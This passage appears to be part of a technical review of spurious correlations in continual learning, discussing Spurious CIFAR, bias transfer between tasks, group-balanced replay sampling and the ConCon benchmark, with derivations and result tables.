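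Good test accuracy in this hypothetical case would therefore not show that a mask had removed colour. The reverse order would be a harder test because, with $\beta$ between 0.08 and 0.53, an ideal bottleneck would discard shape in the 90% environment, and the learner would have to recover it from later data.

A mask on raw pixels, with one fixed value per pixel and channel, also cannot remove colour from coloured digits while preserving their shape. The usual images have one red and one green channel, and each digit appears in only one of them. Hiding the green channel leaves red digits visible but erases green ones, which still reveals the colour and loses the shape of the green digits. Keeping both channels leaves the colour visible. The network itself would have to combine the channels, for example by adding them. A mask is better suited to data in which the spurious cue has its own features,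 such as the separate colour indicators in Online Colored MNIST.

Alesiani, Yu and Yu also report that their method beats other neural bottleneck methods at resisting adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to cause errors, and at recognising inputs unlike the training data. Neither result shows whether a network avoids a cue that reliably predicts the label in training but whose correlation with the label later reverses.

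### The sequential invariant information bottleneck

Zhang, Yu and Chen (2023), in *Sequential Invariant Information Bottleneck*, combine the bottleneck with IRM, which adds the invariance condition that a plain bottleneck lacks. Their method is meant to remove spurious features gradually as environments arrive in sequence, while keeping a compact set of invariant ones. They report that it is effective on three data sets similar to MNIST. Shujian Yu co-wrote this paper, the gated bottleneck paper and the continual IRM paper, so the three sets of results do not come from independent groups.

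Combining the two principles does not by itself solve the problem of missing data, but a learner could still compare environments without storing old examples. Suppose it fits a colour-only classifier to the 90% environment and keeps it unchanged when the 80% environment arrives. On the new data, the old classifier has an average loss of 0.786 bits per image, while a newly fitted colour classifier has a loss of 0.722. The difference of 0.064 bits shows that colour's relation to the label has changed. For a shape classifier, the difference would be zero, apart from sampling error.

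This comparison works only if the features feeding the old classifier stay the same. To correct for the change after detecting it, the learner also needs a representation that still contains shape. A tight bottleneck in the 90% environment would have discarded shape before the learner had any evidence from the second environment that colour was unreliable. In sequential training, it may therefore be safer to keep the bottleneck loose at first and tighten it only after the learner has seen several environments, although this requires more memory or capacity in the meantime.

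## Spurious CIFAR: a coloured square that changes with each environment

In sequential Colored MNIST, the same two colours appear in every environment and only their reliability changes. A shortcut can also vanish when the source of the data changes, as when one hospital's scanner leaves a mark on its images that other scanners don't. *Continual Feature Selection* (Lesort, 2022) tests this case with photographs. Each environment has its own coloured marks, so a learner might learn to ignore them and rely on the objects in the pictures. Plain replay worked fairly well as long as some training images had no mark, but accuracy fell sharply when every image had one.

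### The data

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Lesort merges these into two: means of transport (cars, trucks, ships, aeroplanes and horses) and everything else (birds, cats, dogs, deer and frogs). Each environment gets two new random colours, one per class. Each training image has a 2 by 2 pixel square in its class's colour at a random position, covering 4 of the 1,024 pixels. The test images are the ordinary CIFAR-10 ones, with no squares.

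Each environment can contain all the training photographs or only a subset. If each contains all of them, only the coloured squares change between environments. With only a subset, some environments may also lack useful object features.

The strength of the spurious cue is the share $p$ of training images that have a square. Lesort calls this share a correlation, but it differs from the colour rates in Colored MNIST, where a strength of 80% means that colour contradicts the label on the other 20% of images. In Spurious CIFAR, the other 20% of training images have no square, and the squares on the rest always match the label. A rule that follows the square when there is one and guesses otherwise has a training accuracy of $50 + 50p$ per cent, which is 87.5% at $p = 0.75$ and 100% at $p = 1$. Its test accuracy is always 50%, so a network that scores near 50% on the test may rely entirely on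 squares or may have learned nothing.

### Spurious and locally spurious features

Lesort's definitions use $g(D, Z, y)$, the share of images with label $y$ in data set $D$ that contain feature $Z$. The feature is discriminative for $y$ if

$$g(D, Z, y) \gg g(D, Z, y') \quad \text{for every other label } y'.$$

A spurious feature meets this condition in the training data but not in the test data. A locally spurious feature meets it within one environment but not over the whole sequence of environments.

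*Spurious Features in Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2023) illustrates both with cars and bikes. If all the training cars are red, all the training bikes are white and every test vehicle is blue, colour is spurious. More training data of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

Colour is locally spurious if one environment contains blue cars and yellow bikes, the next contains yellow cars and blue bikes, and the test data contain both vehicles in both colours. In the first environment, $g$ for blue is 1 for cars and 0 for bikes. Over both environments, if they are the same size, it is ½ for each. The learner is misled only because it sees one environment at a time. If it trained on both together, it would learn that colour is useless.

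By these definitions, the coloured squares are spurious but not locally spurious. With $k$ equal-sized environments and no repeated colours, each colour appears on a fraction $p/k$ of one class's images and never on the other's, so it still predicts the label over the whole sequence. The colours in Colored MNIST do too, with 85% accuracy.

A learner can safely discard a feature that disappears if every environment shows all the useful features, because the missing one must then be spurious. But if environments show only some of the useful features, the missing one may be useful and only temporarily absent. A feature can also be misleading for some classes and informative for others, as colour often is, and ignoring it completely then lowers accuracy. Lesort considers the case with both complications the hardest, and possibly unsolvable.

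### Accuracy with and without replay

Finetuning, the simplest method in the comparison, trains on each environment in turn with no memory, which amounts to sequential ERM. The replay baseline fills its buffer at random. Lesort also adapted objectives from research on unseen environments, a field that in Lesort's classification includes IRM and the bottleneck methods of Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues. Each of these objectives also had a replay buffer, so it could compare stored images with current ones. The sequential Colored MNIST experiments had no baseline of this kind.

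When every training image had a square, average test accuracy stayed under 70%, compared with 96.73% when no training images had one. A network could score 70% by recognising the object in 40% of the images and guessing on the rest. At strengths of 75% and below, replay and finetuning ranked best, ahead of the objectives designed for unseen environments.

The training images without a square help explain why finetuning does well. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an environment with all of them and a strength of 75% still contains 12,500 without a square. The network has to learn something about the objects to classify those, and the test images have no square either.

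*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment that shows how lenient this test is. It uses three CIFAR-10 classes and puts a coloured patch in the corner of a fixed share of the dog pictures. The model could still recognise dogs without the patch until almost every training dog had one, but it soon began to classify ships with the patch as dogs. A network could therefore do well on Lesort's test and still misclassify a frog as a means of transport if someone added the wrong square to the picture.

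### What stored examples can correct

Replay helps most when the relation between cue and label reverses. In the car and bike example, a learner in the second environment could conclude that blue means bike. Stored pictures of blue cars are counterexamples to this rule, and in an equal mixture of old and new images, colour matches the correct label only half the time. Lesort calls replay a trivial solution to locally spurious features, but says it can need a lot of data and computation.

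Replay helps less with the squares because an old colour stops appearing rather than changing its meaning. Suppose red marked transport in the first environment and green marks it in the second. Each colour then helps classify only the stored images or only the current ones, while wheels and wings help with both. Replay therefore makes each colour less useful relative to the objects. In Lesort's version, however, the sampler balances the two classes but not the environments. Since the classes are already about equally common, a small buffer contributes few images to each batch.

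At a strength of 100%, the network can easily get around replay by memorising every colour. If red and green mark transport, and blue and yellow mark the other class, it can classify all stored and current images correctly without using the objects in them. A randomly filled buffer contains no images without a square, which could expose this shortcut. *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* (Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues, 2025) addresses the more general problem that a replay memory can preserve shortcuts, and proposes a buffer designed to counter it.

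An invariance penalty would not exclude the memorised list of colours either, because the loss is already close to zero in every environment, as it is with memorised training images. Lesort cites Javed and colleagues for the idea that a learner can come to ignore past spurious features, but their weight-variance gates would probably not exclude the list, because the weight on a colour that has disappeared would stop changing and look stable.

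Methods that protect old knowledge would resist a switch from squares to objects, just as GEM and EWC resist a switch from colour to shape. Lesort points out that a common definition of interference in continual learning would even count such a correction as harm. By this definition, two examples interfere if

$$\nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(x_j, y_j) < 0,$$

so that a step that lowers the loss on one raises it on the other. Yet forgetting can be useful, and resetting some weights may give a network the chance to learn a better solution.

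### Remedies when every image has a square

One method, spectral decoupling, did greatly improve on plain replay at a strength of 100%. It addresses gradient starvation, in which one easy feature reduces the loss so much that the network stops learning others. If the squares already give the correct class a logit of 5, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to that logit has a magnitude of only 0.007, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. The method penalises the squared size of the outputs, which keeps the network from becoming ever more confident in a single cue. Dropout is used for a similar purpose, but Lesort tried rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 before the last layer and found no benefit.

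Using a feature extractor pretrained on other data also helped, presumably because its features respond more to objects than to four coloured pixels. This approach requires that the pretrained model be trustworthy and ignore the spurious cue. Lesort warns against using Spurious CIFAR as a benchmark for robustness, since simple processing designed to handle the squares could solve it. A better benchmark would have cues that are just as easy to learn but harder to detect.

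The experiment also has only two classes and never gives an old colour to the opposite class, so we can't tell how the same methods would handle a reversal, where stored examples would directly contradict the current rule. Researchers have since used more natural cues, though not in standard tests. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) notes that the usual protocols still do not check for spurious correlations, and it evaluates models on data where the cue is skin tone or injected noise.

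### Lower accuracy without forgetting

Lesort tests locally spurious features separately, in class-incremental learning, where each task brings new classes, so tasks are not environments in the sense used so far. A feature that separates the classes within one task may not distinguish them from the classes of another. Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021) had already described this in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*. In their imaginary example, colour is enough to separate the classes within each task, but separating all four classes also requires shape.

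Lesort split CIFAR-10 and three collections of pet, flower and bird pictures into five tasks each. A frozen, pre-trained network supplied the features, and a linear layer learned to choose among the classes of the current task. After each task, Lesort froze the part of the layer used for it, so training on later tasks could not cause forgetting.

The layer was then tested in two ways with the same weights. In the first test, it was given the task each image came from and chose only among that task's classes. In the second, it chose among all classes, and its accuracy was considerably lower.

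Choosing among ten classes is harder than choosing between two, so some loss is inevitable. To estimate how much, Lesort used a nearest-mean layer, which stores the average feature vector of each class and picks the closest. This layer doesn't select features, and its accuracy dropped much less. Another possible cause is that some tasks end up with larger weights or biases than others. The output for class $i$ is

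$$o_i = \|z\|\,\|A_i\|\cos\angle(z, A_i) + b_i,$$

where $z$ is the feature vector, $A_i$ the weights and $b_i$ the bias. A weight-normalised layer removes $\|A_i\|$ and $b_i$, but its results were similar to those of the ordinary layer. Both control layers come from Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Having ruled out these two explanations, Lesort concludes that the linear layer had selected locally spurious features.

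Lesort calls this a proof, which is too strong, because there is a further explanation that the controls do not rule out. Adding the same vector $u$ to the weights of every class in a task raises all its outputs by $u \cdot z$. This leaves the probabilities within the task unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{o_i + u\cdot z}}{\sum_j e^{o_j + u\cdot z}} = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}.$$

But it does change how those outputs compare with the outputs of other tasks. The training loss does not constrain that comparison, so a layer could fail the wider test even if it used only good features. Weight normalisation makes the weight vectors equal in length but does not coordinate their directions. The nearest-mean layer avoids the problem because it measures all distances on one scale, so it differs from the linear layer in more than feature selection.

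In *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, Khademi Nori and Kim (2024) analyse this missing comparison by writing a classifier's loss as a sum over pairs of classes. The ten CIFAR-10 classes form 45 pairs, and five tasks with two classes each cover only 5 of them. Khademi Nori and Kim call the resulting errors task confusion and argue that they aren't forgetting, because the model never learned to tell those classes apart.

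*A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) expresses the same difficulty as a product:

$$P(\text{class} \mid x) = P(\text{class} \mid x, \text{task})\; P(\text{task} \mid x).$$

If a model is right 95% of the time within a task but identifies the task correctly only 60% of the time, its overall accuracy is about 57%, assuming the two kinds of error are independent. Both analyses support Lesort's claim that accuracy can be low without forgetting, but neither requires the classifier to rely on a misleading feature.

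Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues came closer to isolating the features. They split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and trained networks on them with replay. One version compared all the classes seen so far, and the other compared only classes within the same task. They then froze the features and retrained the last layer of both versions on stored images from all classes, which put the outputs on a common scale.

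| Stored images per class | Features trained across tasks (%) | Features trained within tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.1 | 20.1 |
| 20 | 40.6 | 34.8 |
| All | 66.8 | 56.6 |

With all images available, training only within tasks lowered the score by about ten points, which supports the idea that features chosen for one task can be inadequate for the whole set. But the within-task version gained 21.8 points when its memory grew from 20 images per class to all of them, so most of its shortfall with the smaller memory had another cause. Forgetting was not the main cause. With 20 images per class, the version trained across tasks lost only 0.4 points on average when Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues retested it on the classes it had seen by an earlier stage and let it choose only among those. They suspect that the networks missed much of the benefit that learning one task can bring to another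 because they had little stored data.

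## Bias transfer: spurious cues carried forward and backward between tasks

Lesort's experiments show how well learners cope when cues change, but not whether relying on a cue in one task makes a learner rely on it more in another. Lee, Jung and Moon (2024) test this in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* and call the effect bias transfer. A task is biased if a spurious cue predicts the labels in its training data, and a model is biased if its predictions depend on the cue. Bias transfers forward when a biased task makes the model more biased on a later task, and backward when it makes the model more biased on an earlier one.

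The question of whether bias carries over between tasks comes from work by Hadi Salman and colleagues, who found that a pretrained model can keep its bias even after fine-tuning on unbiased data. Continual learning might make this worse, because its methods are designed to prevent forgetting.

### Tasks with different labels

Lee and colleagues use three data sets, and in two of them each task has its own classes:

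- Split CIFAR-100S divides 100 classes of small photographs into ten tasks of ten classes each. In every task, half the classes appear mostly in greyscale and half mostly in colour. At test time, the model knows which task an image belongs to.
- CelebA2 has two tasks made from celebrity portraits, and both ask whether the person is young or old. The mouth is closed in one task and slightly open in the other, and gender is the spurious cue. These two tasks are environments in the sense used so far.
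- Split ImageNet-100C also has ten tasks of ten classes, with random noise added mostly to the images of one class per task. The model has to choose among all the classes it has seen.

Lee and colleagues set the bias of each task on a scale from 0 to 6. In the first two data sets, the cue matches the label half the time at level 0 and 99% of the time at level 6. A CelebA2 task at level 6 has 4,950 young women, 50 young men, 50 old women and 4,950 old men.

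When every task has new classes, a rule such as "greyscale means camel" is useless in the next task. But the network may keep features that respond strongly to whether a picture is greyscale, and the next task's classifier then uses them. To check this, Lee and colleagues compared the network's features for colour and greyscale images from the second task. The features differed more when the first task had been more biased, and when EWC protected the old weights more strongly.

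### Two measures of bias

The main measure is the bias-flipped misclassification rate (BMR), the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after a change to the cue alone, such as converting a colour photograph to greyscale.

Changing only the gender of a face is much harder, so for CelebA the paper uses the difference of classwise accuracy (DCA). This is the accuracy gap between groups within each class, averaged over the classes. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of young women, 60% of young men, 70% of old women and 90% of old men. The gaps are 30 and 20 points, so the DCA is 25%.

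Both measures can be nonzero even for a model that ignores spurious correlations, because greyscale conversion and noise also remove useful information, which can cause errors. The informative quantity is therefore how much each measure changes between two training runs that differ only in how biased one task was.

### Isolating each direction

To measure forward transfer, Lee and colleagues train a model on a first task with bias level 0 or 6, then on an unbiased second task, and measure its bias on the second. To measure backward transfer, they train it on an unbiased first task, then on a second task whose bias level they vary, and measure its bias on the first.

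They also account for how each method balances stability (keeping old knowledge) against plasticity (learning new things freely). If $A_i$ is accuracy on task $i$, they calculate

$$F = A_1^{\text{before task 2}} - A_1^{\text{after task 2}}, \qquad I = A_2^{\text{fine-tuning}} - A_2^{\text{method}}.$$

$F$ measures forgetting, and $I$ measures how far the method falls short of plain fine-tuning on the new task. A low $F - I$ means the method favours stability. Lee and colleagues varied settings such as the strength of EWC's penalty or the size of the replay memory so that they could compare biased and unbiased runs with similar values of $F - I$.

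With plain fine-tuning on Split CIFAR-100S, BMR on the second task was 11.53% after a biased first task and 10.72% after an unbiased one. This 0.8-point gap, averaged over four runs, is weak evidence on its own, but the gap was larger for every continual learning method tested and mostly grew as the settings favoured stability more. These methods included EWC, replay, learning without forgetting (LWF), which penalises changes in the old network's outputs, and PackNet, which reserves and freezes some weights for each task.

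Backward transfer followed the opposite pattern. Fine-tuning generally showed the largest gap, and the other methods' gaps grew as they became more plastic. PackNet had no backward transfer because later training cannot change the weights it uses for earlier tasks, but forward transfer still affected its later tasks.

The choice between stability and plasticity therefore determines which task's bias spreads. On the two object data sets, accuracy was similar whether or not the other task was biased, so the extra bias does not simply reflect a worse model. On CelebA2, accuracy also changed, though less than bias did. Transfer also occurred at level 2 and was stronger when the receiving task was already biased.

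These experiments have no joint-training control, so they do not show that sequential training causes more bias than joint training. In the forward experiment on CelebA2, gender matches the label 99% of the time in the first task and 50% in the second. It would match about 75% of the time in the pooled data, so joint ERM could also learn to use it.

### Watermarks, satellite images and text

*Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023), the preprint of this work, tested a cue that occurs naturally in the data. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark, so networks learn to associate watermarks with cartons. The preprint compared networks trained with replay on sequences with and without the carton class.

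When the first task included cartons, adding a watermark to images from the second task changed 16.3% of correct predictions to wrong ones, compared with 13.8% when the first task had no cartons. The bias also transferred backward. When the second task included cartons, 5.7% of the correctly classified images from the first task were classified as "carton" once they had a watermark. BMR did not reflect this, staying at 29.4% with or without cartons in the second task, because watermarked images tended to move to the newest classes anyway. A single bias score can therefore miss backward transfer when old and new classes compete.

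The final paper also found that bias transferred in both directions between satellite images from 2010 and the 2016 and 2017 images that followed them in training, where the cue was whether the site was in America or Asia. It found the same with two collections of sentence pairs, where words such as "never" were a cue that one sentence contradicted the other.

### Replay when the cue reverses

Replay should cancel a locally spurious cue, as in Lesort's example of cars and bikes. Lee and colleagues tested this on CelebA2 with the largest replay memory. Most of the young people were women in the first task and men in the second. When the faces were otherwise similar in both tasks, DCA was only about 3%. But when mouths were closed in the first task and open in the second, DCA was 63% on the first task and 44% on the second.

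A likely reason is that the network used the mouth to decide which gender rule to apply. In the first task it recognised 240 of 250 young women but only 87 of 250 old women. In the second it recognised 226 of 250 old women but only 92 of 250 young women.

The paper's high accuracy figures for this network, 95.5% and 89.0%, match what one would expect on test data with the same gender skew as the training data. On the balanced set of 1,000 faces per task, its accuracy calculated from the counts is 64.6% and 67.2%. The network that saw similar faces in both tasks scored 79.3% and 75.9%. Storing counterexamples thus helps only if the network cannot easily identify which task they came from.

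### Accumulation over longer sequences

Bias from the first of ten Split CIFAR-100S tasks was still measurable on the tenth, even though the later tasks were all unbiased. Bias in the tenth task also affected the first. As before, greater stability strengthened the forward effect, and greater plasticity strengthened the backward effect.

Bias accumulated across tasks. Lee and colleagues used LWF to train on sequences of five tasks, with zero to four of the first four moderately biased. BMR on the unbiased fifth task rose with the number of biased tasks, especially when the settings favoured stability. Bias from later tasks also accumulated on the first task, mainly when the settings favoured plasticity.

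Biases from different cues can accumulate. When gender was the cue in one CelebA task and smiling in the next, the model was usually more biased toward both cues in a third, unbiased task. With LWF and EWC, the smiling bias transferred most at intermediate regularization strength. Lee and colleagues suggest that a very stable learner learns less of the second task's bias, so it has less to transfer.

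### Group-class balanced greedy sampling

Removing bias after each task can reduce accuracy on earlier tasks. In *Issues for Continual Learning in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, a short workshop paper that preceded the preprint, Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) debiased a model after the second of two tasks. Bias on the second task fell, but so did accuracy on the first, because the debiasing step trained the model further without the first task's data.

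Group-class balanced greedy sampling (BGS) instead corrects all tasks together at the end:

1. Divide the buffer equally among all combinations of task, class and cue value seen so far. Split CIFAR-100S has 200 combinations, so a buffer of 2,000 has room for ten images of each.
2. Store each new image if its combination has not yet filled its share. If the buffer is full, first remove an image from the combination that has the most.
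3. Meanwhile, train the network with any continual learning method. A replay method uses this buffer instead of its own.
4. After the last task, retrain only the network's last layer on the buffer.

In a balanced buffer, the cue does not predict the label, so using it would not help the last layer classify the buffered images. Rare combinations of class and cue can still have too few images to fill their share of the buffer. If 99% of a class's 500 training images are in greyscale, only five colour images are available for the ten places.

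BGS needs the class, task and cue value of every candidate image, so someone has to identify the cue and label the data in advance. IRM needs only a label for the environment each example came from.

The table shows Lee and colleagues' results with the larger of two buffer sizes, 2,000 images for the object data sets and 320 for CelebA8, an eight-task version of CelebA. In CelebA8, the label is blond hair and the cue is gender, with their natural correlation unchanged. iCaRL and EEIL are also replay methods. Bias means DCA for CelebA8 and BMR for the other data sets. All figures are percentages averaged over the tasks.

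| Data set | Method | Accuracy alone | Bias alone | Accuracy with BGS | Bias with BGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100S | LWF | 67.8 | 28.3 | 70.8 | 18.0 |
| Split CIFAR-100S | EWC | 41.1 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 31.9 |
| Split CIFAR-100S | Replay | 67.9 | 25.6 | 66.3 | 18.1 |
| Split CIFAR-100S | PackNet | 55.0 | 33.8 | 55.1 | 29.2 |
| CelebA8 | LWF | 95.5 | 29.4 | 94.2 | 23.1 |
| CelebA8 | EWC | 95.0 | 28.4 | 89.7 | 16.7 |
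| CelebA8 | Replay | 94.9 | 27.3 | 94.7 | 24.8 |
| Split ImageNet-100C | Replay | 31.9 | 28.9 | 33.4 | 21.8 |
| Split ImageNet-100C | iCaRL | 36.8 | 34.6 | 41.8 | 12.9 |
| Split ImageNet-100C | EEIL | 46.5 | 26.5 | 43.0 | 17.5 |

The replay rows are the fairest test of BGS because replay stores the same number of images with or without it. LWF, EWC and PackNet store none on their own, so part of the accuracy they gain with BGS may come from seeing old examples again. BGS reduced replay's bias by about seven points on each of the object data sets, but by only 2.5 points on CelebA8.

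BGS usually leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the features may remain biased, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Because iCaRL classifies by comparing features, BGS retrained the whole network in that case. This produced the largest drop in bias, which is consistent with the concern about biased features.

Lee and colleagues also combined continual learners with Group DRO, a debiasing method that uses group labels to minimise the worst-performing group's loss. On Split CIFAR-100S, LWF had a BMR of 26.1% with Group DRO, well above the 18.0% with BGS. On Split ImageNet-100C, Group DRO made EEIL less accurate and slightly more biased. On CelebA8, the two methods were about equal, with LWF's DCA at 23.7% with Group DRO and 23.1% with BGS. In the preprint's version of CelebA8, which used artificially controlled biases, Group DRO reduced EWC's bias to 21.8%, while BGS left it at 32.7% but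 was more accurate. The evidence for choosing BGS over Group DRO is therefore strong on the object data sets and weak on faces.

### Later work and pretrained models

Pretraining on ordinary photographs does not remove the problem. Capitani and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on eight CelebA tasks, each with a different attribute to predict and a 95% correlation with gender. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and cue in each task, then averaged over tasks. Plain fine-tuning scored 14.9%, DER++ (a strong replay method) scored 21.8%, and BGS scored 55.7%.

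Their own method, Learning without Shortcuts, reached 58.8% without group labels. Examples that fit a shortcut tend to have a low loss early in training, so the method fills its buffer with examples from across the range of losses. In a separate comparison, storing examples at random instead reduced worst-group accuracy from 57.0% to 17.9%. On a second set of CelebA attributes, BGS did better, with 56.6% against 50.9% for Learning without Shortcuts. On tumour images, where the hospital was the cue and the test data included a hospital absent from training, Learning without Shortcuts reached 80.4% and BGS 77.6%.

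*BiasPruner* (Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, 2024) also works without labels for the cue. For each task, it first trains the network in a way that exaggerates its preference for easy examples. It then removes the units that respond most to those examples, fine-tunes the rest with more weight on hard examples, and freezes the resulting subnetwork. On skin disease images with skin tone as the cue, it reached 51.2% accuracy, compared with 41.4% for PackNet and 50.1% for PackNet with resampling to balance skin tones. Resampling requires skin-tone labels, so much of the gain is also available to someone who has them.

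*Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* compares BGS and BiasPruner on a pretrained network. BGS scored 56.9% on the skin images and 51.4% on Split ImageNet-100C, and BiasPruner scored 58.1% and 48.5%. The paper's own method, which trains the network to base its predictions on meaningful parts of the object, reached 60.5% and 64.2%. We can't tell from these accuracies alone, without BMR, how much of the improvement comes from relying less on the cue.

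None of these three comparisons varies one task's bias while holding the others fixed, so they support the remedies more than they replicate bias transfer. *ErrorEraser* (2025) comes closer, though it studies wrong labels rather than spurious cues. Wrong labels in the first task increased forgetting of that task and reduced accuracy on a clean second task.

Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, test whether earlier training makes a network more likely to adopt a new shortcut. Their first task has no planted cue, and in the second, every image from two of the four classes has a magenta patch. When the patch was covered, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 60.8% for a network trained from scratch, but rose from 60.1% to 67.6% for the continual learner DER++, so DER++ was not using the patch as a shortcut. This is a weak test, because the network trained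 from scratch barely used the patch either. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about whether most continual learners ended up more or less accurate than that network.

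## ConCon: joint training finds the rule and sequential training does not

The bias-transfer experiments had no joint-training control, so they could not show how much harm comes from training in sequence. In *Where is the Truth?*, Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024) built a data set, ConCon, that allows this comparison. In one version, a network trained on all the data at once learned the true rule almost perfectly. The same network did much worse when the same data accumulated over three stages. Most of the drop in performance came from the order in which the spurious cues appeared, and a smaller part came from starting each stage with already trained weights.

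### The images and the rule

ConCon extends CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Every image shows four objects, each of which is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, and one of eight colours. An image is positive if it contains a sphere and a small cube, and negative otherwise. This rule holds in all three training tasks, so the tasks are environments in the sense used here.

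Each task also has a shortcut. In the first task, every positive image contains a blue object and no negative image does. The shortcut is a metal object in the second task and a large object in the third. A learner can therefore score 100% on any single task without using shape. Each task has 6,000 training images, half of them positive.

The final test uses images that Busch and colleagues call unconfounded. Half are positive, and apart from the rule, their properties vary at random.

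The data set has two versions, which differ in whether a task's cue can appear in other tasks. In the disjoint version, blue objects appear only in the positive images of the first task. A watermark that only one data source uses would be a cue of this kind. In the strict version, blue objects can also appear in both positive and negative images of the other two tasks.

### What each version allows a learner to conclude

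Let $g$ be true of an image that contains a sphere and a small cube, and let $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ be true of images that contain a blue, a metal and a large object. The symbols $\wedge$, $\vee$ and $\Rightarrow$ mean "and", "or" and "implies". In the strict version, the positive images of task $t$ satisfy both $g$ and $c_t$, and the negative images satisfy neither. A learned rule $r$ that classifies all of them correctly must therefore obey

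$$g \wedge c_t \;\Rightarrow\; r \;\Rightarrow\; g \vee c_t.$$

Both the true rule, $r = g$, and the shortcut, $r = c_t$, meet this condition. A learner with all three tasks has to meet three such conditions at once, and together they amount to

$$g \wedge (c_1 \vee c_2 \vee c_3) \;\Rightarrow\; r \;\Rightarrow\; g \vee (c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge c_3).$$

If an image contains one or two of the cues, both ends of this chain equal $g$, so $r$ must agree with the true rule.

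The disjoint version has fewer kinds of training image, so its conditions are weaker:

$$g \wedge (\text{exactly one of } c_1, c_2, c_3) \;\Rightarrow\; r \;\Rightarrow\; g \vee c_1 \vee c_2 \vee c_3.$$

The rule $r = c_1 \vee c_2 \vee c_3$ meets these conditions. It classifies an image as positive if the image contains any of the cues, and it does not depend on spheres or cubes. A sequential learner can build this rule step by step, because at every stage it is correct to classify an image as positive if it contains any cue seen so far.

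The table shows which answers the combined data of all three tasks force on a learner.

| Cues in the image | Sphere and small cube? | Disjoint data | Strict data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Open | Open |
| None | No | Negative | Negative |
| One | Yes | Positive | Positive |
| One | No | Open | Negative |
| Two | Yes | Open | Positive |
| Two | No | Open | Negative |
| Three | Yes | Open | Positive |
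| Three | No | Open | Open |

Even the strict data do not determine the label of every image, but this lowers a learner's accuracy only a little. If the properties of the four objects are independent, a random image contains metal with probability $1 - (1/2)^4$, or 94%. The probability is about the same for a large object, and for blue it is $1 - (7/8)^4$, or 41%. Roughly 36% of negative test images therefore contain all three cues, and hardly any positive ones contain none. Any rule that fits all three strict tasks should score at least about 80% on the unconfounded images. Busch and colleagues argue that a learner will most likely learn $g$, because every alternative consists of $g$ plus further conditions.

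In the disjoint version, a learner that follows the "any cue" rule will do no better than guessing at test time. More than 99% of random images contain at least one cue, so the learner labels nearly all of them positive.

### One image in both versions

Suppose an image contains two small rubber cubes, one red and one grey, and two small rubber cylinders, one blue and one green. Blue is the only cue present, and the correct answer is negative because the image has no sphere.

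In the strict version, this image cannot belong to the first task, whose negative images contain no blue. It can be a negative image in the second or third task, where it contradicts the rule that blue means positive. If one of the cubes were metal and the blue cylinder were yellow, the image could be a negative in the first or third task and would contradict the rule that metal means positive. A learner that must classify all these images correctly at once cannot rely on any single cue.

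A sequential learner can avoid the conflict by switching rules. It learns the blue rule in the first task, and when the second task contradicts that rule, it can switch to metal, which correctly classifies every image in that task. In the third task it can switch again, to large objects. It doesn't have to consider shape unless it must still classify the earlier images correctly.

In the disjoint version, the original image cannot appear in any task. A learner that follows the "any cue" rule will classify it as positive at test time, and no training image could have corrected the mistake.

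### Disjoint data: no forgetting and no rule

Most of the experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image network, and each result is an average over five runs. The network reached 97.0% when trained directly on unconfounded images, so it can learn the rule. It scored between 47.7% and 50.4% on the unconfounded images after training on the disjoint tasks, whatever the method, and joint training gave 50.0%.

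Replay almost completely prevented forgetting here, even with a buffer of only 100 images. After the third task, the network correctly classified 100.0% of the first task's test images and 99.6% of the second's. With plain sequential training, those figures were 50.0% and 63.6%. But replay scored 50.1% on the unconfounded images. After the second and third tasks, the networks classified almost all of these images as positive, as the "any cue" rule would.

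Joint training fails too, so the order of the data does not cause the failure. An invariance penalty would not exclude the "any cue" rule, just as it would not exclude the memorised list of colours in Spurious CIFAR. To rule out the "any cue" rule, a learner would need different data, such as negative images that contain a cue.

### Strict data: the gap between joint and sequential training

On the strict data, joint training reached 95.7%, close to the network's accuracy when trained on unconfounded images. The table gives test accuracies in per cent after the last task. The first four columns of figures are for ResNet-18. The last is for a neuro-symbolic model, which turns an image into a list of objects and their properties and then classifies the list.

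| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Unconfounded | Unconfounded, neuro-symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 49.1 | 48.9 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| EWC | 49.1 | 48.9 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| Replay, 100 images | 54.6 | 59.6 | 96.4 | 51.0 | 61.2 |
| BGS, 100 images | 50.1 | 49.1 | 99.6 | 49.5 | 51.3 |
| GDUMB, 100 images | 57.5 | 54.2 | 53.6 | 50.4 | 56.7 |
| Progressive networks | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 49.2 | 49.9 |
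| Cumulative training | 85.9 | 91.0 | 88.8 | 72.6 | 69.9 |
| Cumulative training, shuffled tasks | 95.2 | 96.7 | 95.3 | 89.5 | 70.1 |
| Joint training | 98.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 95.7 | 70.8 |

Replay with the same small buffer fails to prevent forgetting in the strict version. Many of the new negative images there contain blue objects, which contradict the network's old rule, so the network loses that rule. In the disjoint version, the network can keep its old rule and add "or metal" to it.

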